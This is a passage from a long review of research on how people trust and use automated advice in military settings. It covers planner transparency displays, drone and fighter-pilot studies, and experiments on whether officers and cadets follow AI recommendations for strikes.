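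The planner was good but known to be imperfect, so Clare expected less trust to produce more intervention and better searches. A computer model predicted that unfavourable comments would raise the area covered by 9% compared with no comments, and that favourable ones would lower it by 4%. The published abstract reports that frequent video-game players were more inclined to over-trust the planner, and that those primed towards lower trust did 10% better than those primed towards higher trust. The thesis gives a more mixed picture:

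| Measure | All 48 participants | The 18 frequent gamers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust during the missions | 24% higher after favourable than after unfavourable comments | 35% higher |
| Area covered | No significant difference | 10% lower after favourable than after unfavourable comments (p = 0.086) |
| Missions with a mistaken strike | 14, of which 11 followed unfavourable comments | 5, with no significant difference between groups |

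The 10% gap comes from five gamers who read unfavourable comments and six who read favourable ones. If the comments had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. The analysis also appears to treat each person's two missions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value fell to 0.046 in one subset, but that subset had only eight missions per group. None of the five hypotheses Clare set out in advance concerned gamers.

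The comparison also does not show that lowering trust helped. Both groups had read comments, and gamers who had read unfavourable ones did not have significantly lower trust than gamers who had read none. Favourable comments may instead have made gamers passive. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments asked for new schedules more often and added more search tasks than those who had read favourable ones, which fits either explanation. Across all participants, gaming frequency had almost no correlation with the area covered (0.008), so any extra trust among gamers did not make them worse at the main task.

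The most serious consequence was mistaken strikes, meaning attacks on friendly targets or attacks that broke the rules of engagement. They occurred in 11 of the 32 missions flown after unfavourable comments, compared with 3 of the other 64. The published abstract does not mention these strikes. People who had read unfavourable comments also took longer to answer two of the messages sent during the mission, by 61% and 46%, than people who had read favourable ones. Clare's preferred explanation for the strikes is that people had less attention to spare and so missed an instruction or misidentified a target. If so, distrusting the scheduler took their attention from the weapon decisions, which the scheduler did not make.

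Clare also tried to influence operators with a graph that compared their results with a reference line. Half saw a line based on the best earlier operators, and half saw one based on the worst. The line based on the best operators did not improve performance. In their comments, 79% of the people who saw it described pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the others. The people who saw it also reported 30% lower confidence than the others.

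The effect of the comments did not last. By the end of the experiment, a trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the three groups. Such comments also shift trust in the planner as a whole, but an operator needs to know which plan to change.

### What a planner should show

The US Army Research Laboratory tried to supply that knowledge through the display. Its researchers developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out three levels of information that an agent (here, the planning software) should give its human supervisor. The levels correspond to a common account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next.

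| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, current state and proposed action | "Send drone 2 to search the harbour" |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the proposal | "It is the closest vehicle with an infrared camera" |
| 3 | Expected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | "Arrival in 6 minutes, but the wind forecast is uncertain" |

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on participants who each acted as the operator of several kinds of vehicle. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and ranked them. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block at each level of transparency. In three missions per block, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent made the agent's first choice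 wrong.

As the agent's transparency increased, participants accepted more of its correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones. Trust and ratings of the display's usability also rose, but workload and response time did not.

The source of the errors helps explain this result. The operator knew things the plan did not take into account, and displaying the plan's reasons makes such gaps easier to spot. If the display shows that drone 2 is going to the harbour because it is the closest drone, an operator who has just read that the harbour is off limits can see what the plan missed. The display would be much less useful if a faulty sensor had put the target in the wrong place, because every reason would then look sensible. The agent was also wrong in more than a third of the missions, which gave participants good cause to read the reasons each time.

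Further Army work mostly supported the model. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers displays for infantry working with a ground robot and for an operator managing a mixed team of vehicles. In both, more transparency went with better team performance and better-calibrated trust. Information about uncertainty had less consistent effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding it did not raise trust any further. That may be a good outcome, since accurate information about uncertainty should not always make people trust a planner more. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), uncertainty information seemed to make the interface less usable, although performance improved and operators relied more on key parts of the display.

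Clare and his co-authors tested a more active kind of transparency, in which operators could change the weights in the planner's objective function during a mission. Operators could learn something about how the planner works by, for example, giving more weight to searching and seeing the routes change. Participants rated their performance and confidence highest when they could select several objectives at once, and they had better situation awareness and more spare attention. However, mission performance did not differ significantly from that with the other versions.

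### Advice that varies in reliability

The Australian vehicle-selection task is simpler than planning, and each mission has a correct answer, so researchers can measure both kinds of error in how people use its "Recommender". In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) gave some participants a Recommender that was right 65% of the time and others one that was right 90% of the time. Within each group, some saw more of the reasoning behind the advice than others.

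People with the less reliable Recommender rejected more of its good advice, and the fuller display eliminated this extra disuse. It did not prevent the misuse that came with the more reliable Recommender, and Gegoff and colleagues linked that misuse to reduced monitoring and verification. Explanations help a sceptical operator recognise good advice, but they do little for an operator who has stopped reading them. A unit that fields a planner only after tests show it to be reliable will put its operators in the conditions where the fuller display helped least with wrong advice.

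Loft and colleagues measured checking directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants could verify the Recommender's advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. With a more transparent display, they used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk missions, while their accuracy stayed about the same. This saved effort, but if the displayed reasons rested on bad data, operators would have given up a separate check that might have exposed the problem.

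The Australian study with signal detection measures found that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the automation. Bhaskara, who reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency, found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome and called for research on which information helps in which context.

Mercado's participants were no slower with more information, and Gegoff's were faster, although the extra reading was expected to slow them down. But they dealt with one mission at a time and only had to choose between two plans or pick one vehicle. If an explanation takes three seconds to read, reading explanations for all ten assignments in a larger plan would take 30 seconds, the entire interval between proposals in the busiest MIT condition. Tatasciore and Loft found that even in the simple task, a fuller display did not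 remove the harm done by a short deadline. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that military personnel in early tests of missile-planning displays found that a detailed display overloaded them and a graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem.

Most of these participants were not experienced operators, who might read a display differently because they know which details matter. However, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 professional ship navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* and asked them to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. This task tests understanding more directly than it tests willingness to follow advice.

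### Fighter pilots and simulated drones

Laboratory studies had found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable aid lowers people's trust in reliable aids beside it. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether the effect occurs among experienced fighter pilots when one of several uncrewed vehicles is faulty (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*).

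Thirteen active and retired pilots, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, completed six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four drones, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two. The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly when an unreliable one flew beside them. The unreliable drones raised workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload. Giving the drones different names and suggested capabilities made no clear difference.

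The study could have missed a modest pull-down effect because it included only 52 encounters with a faulty drone, four for each of 13 pilots. Lyons called for replication with other samples. The pilots were also told to look for errors, and they could see those errors in the drones' behavior, which would not be possible with a drone that flew perfectly while carrying out a bad plan.

Judging each drone separately can also be a mistake. A damaged sensor on one drone is little reason to distrust the other three, but a fault in software that all four run is a reason to distrust them all. A pilot who sees only the odd behaviour may be unable to tell which fault caused it, so a useful display would indicate whether the drones share the faulty component.

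The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2025) describes research on how pilots manage several uncrewed fighters from the cockpit, particularly when they order those aircraft to attack.

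## Decisions to use force

Advice on a target can lead to someone's death, whether it goes to a pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft or an officer approving a strike from a headquarters. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will approve without question whatever an AI system proposes. The laws of war require attackers to verify that a target is a military objective. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that debate about this duty has focused on human operators' lack of time, knowledge and impartiality.

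In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe optimists who expect AI to make targeting more precise and so spare civilians. Pessimists fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care, and that their moral judgement will weaken from lack of use. Both groups assume that soldiers will pay attention to the AI's advice.

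Reports from Gaza add to the pessimists' fears. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that an Israeli system called Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The experiments in the same article are evidence against those fears.

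### Strikes on human and machine intelligence

Shereshevsky did the research with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. According to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of doubts about the AI's limits and who would be accountable.

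*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The team built a replica of a real decision support system for targeting and asked participants to judge proposed strikes. The intelligence behind a strike came either from the system or from human intelligence officers.

Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence than on an algorithm's recommendation. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). In the second experiment, participants also saw the source data behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap, but according to the more cautious published abstract, explanations reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's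 summary on Schneier on Security, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

The participants in this study were military personnel from a country that uses such systems in war, which in one respect makes it the strongest evidence on the question. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. The participants knew that nobody would die, and they may have wanted to appear careful. Wanting to appear careful would lower approval of both human and machine proposals, so it could explain the gap only if people thought a machine-proposed strike looked worse than a human-proposed one.

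Shereshevsky reports the direction of the gap but not its size. The account also reports no evidence of automation bias, but a comparison of approval rates can support only a narrow version of that claim. If officers approved 90% of human-sourced strikes and 80% of machine-sourced ones, each after a glance, they would be favoring the human source without properly checking strikes from either one.

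### When refusing a strike is reasonable

Lower approval of machine-proposed strikes is algorithm aversion only if the machine's advice is at least as good as the alternative. Suppose a strike is worth 100 if the target is genuine and nothing if it is not, and an officer believes human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 85%. The strike's expected value is then 90 if the analysts propose it and 85 if the software does. If the strike would do 20 units of harm to bystanders, the officer approves it from either source, but if it would do 88, the officer approves it only from the analysts.

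An officer with no special dislike of machines might still approve fewer strikes recommended by software than by analysts if the officer judged the software slightly less reliable. A small difference in estimated reliability matters only when the case for the strike is close, and high collateral damage makes more cases close. Detailed source data would reduce the effect of that difference, since the officer could judge the target directly and depend less on the source's general record. The Israeli results fit this account as well as they fit aversion to machines. Which explanation is correct depends on whether the software really is less reliable than the analysts.

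Like a log of overrides, an approval rate does not show whether officers refused the right cases. Suppose that 70 of every 100 proposals are sound. With human intelligence, officers approve 56 sound proposals and 12 unsound ones. With machine intelligence, they approve only 50 in total, which could come about in very different ways:

| | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | Total approved |
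|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Machine intelligence, careful officers | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Machine intelligence, dismissive officers | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The careful officers give up ten sound strikes and prevent eight unsound ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who considers killing the wrong people much worse than missing a target. The dismissive officers do worse on both counts. To distinguish the two groups, researchers would have to insert errors in proposals from both sources and give both sources the same track record.

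### Two experiments with worthless advice

Other experiments did include wrong advice, and in one of them people followed it readily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students and then with 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for about two thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

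After participants gave their first answer, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed. Participants did not know that its responses were random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants did not learn whether any of their answers were right.

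| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The students kept some ability to tell when they had been right. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers, whether right or wrong, about 46% of their final answers would have been right instead of 53.8%. The online participants' averages show no such ability, although according to the researchers' statistical model, people in both experiments were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

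Uncertainty explains much of the switching. Students who reversed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Switching would have been sensible if they were right, but the robot disagreed half the time, and an independent adviser who disagrees that often with someone who is usually right must be guessing. Few people would work this out over twelve trials without feedback.

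The robot's random agreement also made people who kept their answer about 16 points more confident. The robot's appearance mattered little. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and a talkative humanoid persuaded people only slightly more often than a machine that displayed text (67.9% against 65.1%).

Australian cadets, by contrast, ignored advice that was no better. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked 81 cadets to act as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds showing a stranger with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

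Some clips carried text labels like those that object-recognition software produces. Overall, half the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear footage, so the researchers showed blurred footage to another 27. The labels again made no significant difference, though a moderate effect could go undetected in a group that small.

The object in the stranger's hand mattered far more. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a wrongly labelled person in military clothing, seen in clear footage, was 93.7% if the person held a rifle and 32.1% if the person held an unusually shaped camera. Cadets shot the person with the camera about two times in three in clear footage and about four times in five in blurred footage.

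Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that cadets hesitated to fire. They report that cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. These figures contradict the model unless they are shares of the cadets' own choices, meaning that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right but only 68.9% of shots were. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots in clear footage hit someone without a weapon. The cadets mostly stayed confident even when they were wrong.

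Ignoring the AI's labels was a sound policy because they were wrong half the time. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be incorrect, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The experiment therefore shows little about how they would treat reliable labels. For future tests, the researchers recommend labels that are right 80% of the time.

The results probably differ from those of the drone experiment because participants had different evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants had a fading memory of an image and no way to detect the robot's mistakes. The cadets could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds and compare what they saw with the label. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they perceive directly to second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters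 may be closer to Holbrook's participants, since the officer often sees only what the system or an analyst supplies.

### Advice about values

Some advice on the use of force concerns values, such as how many civilian deaths to accept to save soldiers. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 US military cadets who spent three months in a realistic command-and-control simulation with an adviser. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse.

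The cadets made a choice, received written advice to minimise total deaths even at the expense of civilians, and chose again. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, and the rate was almost the same with the robot adviser (49%) as with the human one (48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed, 28 changed again, and about half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

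No group in the study answered three times without advice, so some of the change in answers may come from being asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between advisers. Such a dilemma has no correct answer, so the changes can show that advice had an influence but not that anyone made an error.

Stated trust did not match behaviour here either. Cadets with the robot were more likely to write that they distrusted its moral judgement, yet they changed their answers about as much as the others. Few said they were simply following the adviser. Most justified the new answer in moral terms, first by the number of lives saved and later by the duty to protect civilians, so a commander reading their reasons would not have seen how much the advice had contributed.

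### Advice that people must ask for

A US Army Research Laboratory announcement, *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), seems to contradict this evidence of influence. It reported that two thirds of human decisions disagreed with an AI, regardless of how many errors the AI made. The underlying paper, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), studied 529 online workers playing a game about restaurants.

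In each round, the player and two simulated companions ordered a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill. The expensive dish earned a player more in any single round, but the companions tended to copy the player's last order, so the best choice depended on how they responded over time. An AI adviser estimated the companions' habits and recommended a dish, but only if the player moved the mouse over its picture.

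Players' choices matched the adviser's latest recommendation in about a third of rounds. With only two dishes, random choices would match about half the time. The lower rate suggests that in many rounds players had not consulted the adviser at all, rather than seeing its advice and rejecting it. The claim about errors also needs qualifying, because errors did reduce the use of a version that required players to enter their own estimates.

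Players did worse because they neglected the adviser. They chose the best dish in 59% of rounds, while the flawless version of the adviser chose it in 78%. The flawless version missed some rounds because it also had to learn the companions' habits. Players who claimed more familiarity with such games used the advice less and did worse, although they reported trusting the adviser more. Explanations raised the use of advice only among those who claimed the least familiarity, from about 30% to about 40%.

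The decisions about dishes put no lives at risk, and the Army's role was to help run the study, so it is weak evidence about willingness to kill. It is relevant to how software should offer targeting advice. The MIT students who forgot to use their Tomahawk planner under pressure had the same problem, which does not arise when a proposed target appears on an officer's screen.

### What could reconcile the results

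| Study | Participants | What the machine supplied | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence for a proposed strike | Approved less often than on human intelligence |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online participants | A random second opinion | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers it disputed |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Video labels, half of them wrong | Showed no detectable effect |
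| *Robots in the moral loop* | 62 US cadets | Moral advice | Changed 48% of answers, as with a human adviser |
| Schaffer and colleagues | 529 online workers | Game advice on request | Matched it in a third of rounds |

Holbrook's participants followed random advice about whether to kill, so high stakes alone do not make people sceptical. But they were more willing to change their judgement of people on the ground from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy. The Israeli personnel were likewise most reluctant to act on machine intelligence when many civilians were at risk.

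The consequences of doing nothing differed, however. Holbrook's team told participants that sparing an enemy would also get civilians killed, which left them no safe choice. An officer who refuses a proposed strike can often wait for better intelligence. The same officer might accept the machine's recommendation much sooner at an air-defence console, where holding fire may get the unit hit.

**Order of judgement and advice.** In the drone and moral-dilemma experiments, participants gave an answer, then received advice and were invited to change their minds. People who have already answered experience advice as a challenge or a confirmation, and the invitation may itself suggest that their first answer was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order when cadets and members of the public identified aircraft. In the Israeli study, participants were shown a proposal and its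 source, and their judgement was whether to approve it. Comparing a switching rate from one design with an approval rate from the other therefore reveals little about which group trusted machines more.

Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people hand a hard decision to a machine to protect themselves from guilt. That would make officers approve more strikes. The Belgian cadets and officers in Salatino's drone task felt less responsible when they had an AI recommendation. But blame could also make officers approve fewer strikes, because an officer may find it harder to defend a mistaken strike that software proposed than one that a colleague's intelligence supported. None of the five experiments varied who would be held responsible, so the effect of blame remains uncertain.

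*Black Box Warfare* compared machine intelligence with human intelligence, but a real commander may receive a mixture of the two. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes media reports that the Israeli system Gospel generates a target, a human analyst confirms it, and a commander then approves or rejects it. The Israeli military says it aims for the system's recommendation to match an analyst's completely before any strike.

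An analyst's agreement with the software is good evidence when the analyst reached the recommendation independently, but it may only repeat the software's answer if the analyst saw that first. The commander then receives a target endorsed by a colleague, and may never apply any extra caution they have towards machines. In that case, the analyst's checking matters more than the commander's attitude to AI.

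The number of proposals also matters. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the human-found targets and only half of the AI-found ones, strikes would still rise from 90 a year to more than 9,000. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this erodes restraint even when every target is lawful, because the law permits such attacks but does not require them, and limited capacity used to prevent many of them. One remedy they discuss is to presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

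A large number of targets also leaves less time to check each one. Checking each of Lavender's 37,000 targets for ten minutes would take more than 6,000 hours, while 20 seconds each would take about 200. None of the five experiments gave participants a queue that long.

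## Expertise, rank and experience with AI

Most participants in these experiments were students, cadets or members of the public, whereas the people who approve strikes or run an air-defence battery usually have years of service. That experience combines several things that experiments need to separate. Domain skill means being able to do the task unaided, such as telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. AI knowledge means understanding how the software works and fails. Rank usually reflects long service, but it also brings a staff and responsibility for their work. A radar sergeant may have great skill and little AI knowledge, and a general who last sat at a console twenty years ago may have little of either.

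### How skill changes the value of advice

Skilled people should follow an aid less often than novices do, because they are more likely to be right when they disagree with it. If there are two possible labels and the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the chance that the aid is right in a disagreement is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

where a is the aid's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy alone. For an aid that is right 85% of the time, the formula gives these results:

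| Person's accuracy alone | Chance that the aid is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% |

A novice who overrides this aid in most disagreements loses accuracy, while an expert who is right 95% of the time gains accuracy by doing the same. Researchers therefore need to know how well each person does alone before they treat frequent overrides as aversion. Skill should also make each check quicker and more likely to expose an error, so more checks are worth an expert's time. But people can misjudge their own skill. In the restaurant game, players who claimed familiarity with such games did worse than the others.

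### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of AI knowledge in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. A sentence beside the advice said either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that testing was still under way.

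Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI reject its advice, people who know a little accept too much of it, and people who know a lot accept about as much as they should. They scored each person's AI background by combining quiz answers, exposure to the subject, and experience with AI applications and programming. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, and then fell to 16% at the highest.

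The curve has the expected shape, but it shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it cannot show directly that people in the middle relied on the AI too much. By the same measure, people with the most AI background were less willing to follow the AI than those with the least, so they could equally be the most averse to it.

The 16% figure is also an extrapolation. The published coefficients give 16% only at a background score of 1, but the highest score in the survey was about 0.9. At 0.9 the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the survey included very few AI experts.

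A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn gives the theory better support. Among people who had done badly in practice, switching answers after AI advice replaced a wrong answer with a right one about 50% of the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Participants could not tell from the AI which of its answers were wrong, so those with more AI background probably looked harder at the aircraft. A high background score may partly reflect education or attention to the task.

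Domain skill had a simpler effect. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while people who got all five right switched 18% of the time. The best performers also paid more attention to the description of the AI, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still under test. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, which is close to guessing.

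The advice was no more reliable than a guess, because the researchers chose at random whether it was right. A "well-tested" adviser was therefore wrong as often as an untested one. Participants didn't know this, and after the practice rounds they received no feedback that might have revealed it.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

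The main results come from the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public). The researchers concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms.

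These percentages differ from the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier because their denominators appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 such trials and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The published totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592. The table adds estimates that assume the advice was right in exactly half of these trials.

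| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated share of trials with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The over-reliance rates are thus about twice the headline figures, but cadets still did better by roughly the same ratio. The researchers' own regression, which used only trials with wrong advice, gives similar rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

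The aversion figures are harder to interpret. They probably include trials in which the participant had already given the right answer and the advice agreed, so there was nothing to switch to. That would explain why participants appear to have rejected nine tenths of correct advice, a surprisingly high rate.

If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice (77% of the time), right advice would have contradicted them in only about 59 of 258 trials. They switched in 29, so they rejected about half of the right advice that disagreed with them. The public was right 52% of the time during practice, so by the same calculation they switched in 78 of about 382 disagreements and rejected about 80% of such advice. On these assumptions, the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

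The estimate is uncertain because the researchers don't report how often first answers were right in the timed trials. If cadets were right 70% of the time and the public 65%, the rejection rates would be about 62% and 72%. Neither pair of rates shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because an aid that is right half the time is worse than a cadet who is right 77% of the time, and a cadet who ignored it completely would have lost nothing.

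The description of the adviser's testing affected cadets more than the public. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but cadets switched less than the public in both.

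Kahn and her co-authors see this as a sign of justified confidence, since evidence of testing is a good reason to trust a system. In this experiment, however, the description of testing did not indicate how accurate the tool was. The cadets' habit would help them when test reports are honest, but a supplier could exploit it with exaggerated claims. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's own confidence indicators, but the experiment showed no such indicators, only the sentence about testing.

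### Why the cadets made fewer errors

The cadets' better practice scores are one possible reason. There were only two labels, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets therefore probably had more opportunities to make this error than the public did. But they also had better reason to keep their answers, since they had learned from the practice feedback that they were good at the task.

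The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's in a regression that adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its effect. Neither practice score nor AI background had a detectable effect of its own. The cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but the regression does not support the idea that their AI knowledge protected them.

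The two surveys also took place three years apart. The public answered in 2022, before most people were familiar with chatbots that state falsehoods fluently. The researchers argue that the gap does not matter because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. The first argument applies to identifying aircraft, but the study measured whether people accept a machine's opinion. Three years of daily AI use could have made people more trusting or warier, and only a new public sample from 2025 could show which.

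Other differences between the groups make it harder still to credit military education. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the public. West Point also selects its students, who may have been unusually careful before they arrived. Nobody randomly assigned people to attend the academy or take its AI courses, so the study cannot show that the training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

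The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did and saw more benefits in it, but they were also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Their overall trust score was slightly higher than the public's (0.61 against 0.59), although they followed the advice less often.

### What officers say they trust

Cadets have little authority and no command experience. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey experiment in which Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied officers with much more of both. The officers were at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and nearly 100 gave usable answers.

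Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equally capable enemy. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

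Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.47, just under the neutral midpoint, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. Officers also trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, but it made no clear difference whether US adversaries or allies had adopted the same technology. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems without a human to hold accountable.

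These preferences are sensible, but they concern a kind of technology. No officer received a recommendation, so the officers had no chance to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. An officer who says that a system should be 95% precise may still fail to notice that a particular label is wrong. The descriptions also revealed how many people had died and how much the system had contributed to the mission, which a commander would not know when deciding whether to accept advice.

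Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario describes a technology used on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply the same considerations at every level of war and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. He also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

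Trust differed only slightly by rank within this group, which consisted mostly of officers at similar stages of their careers. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports a clearer difference after giving the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme that trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

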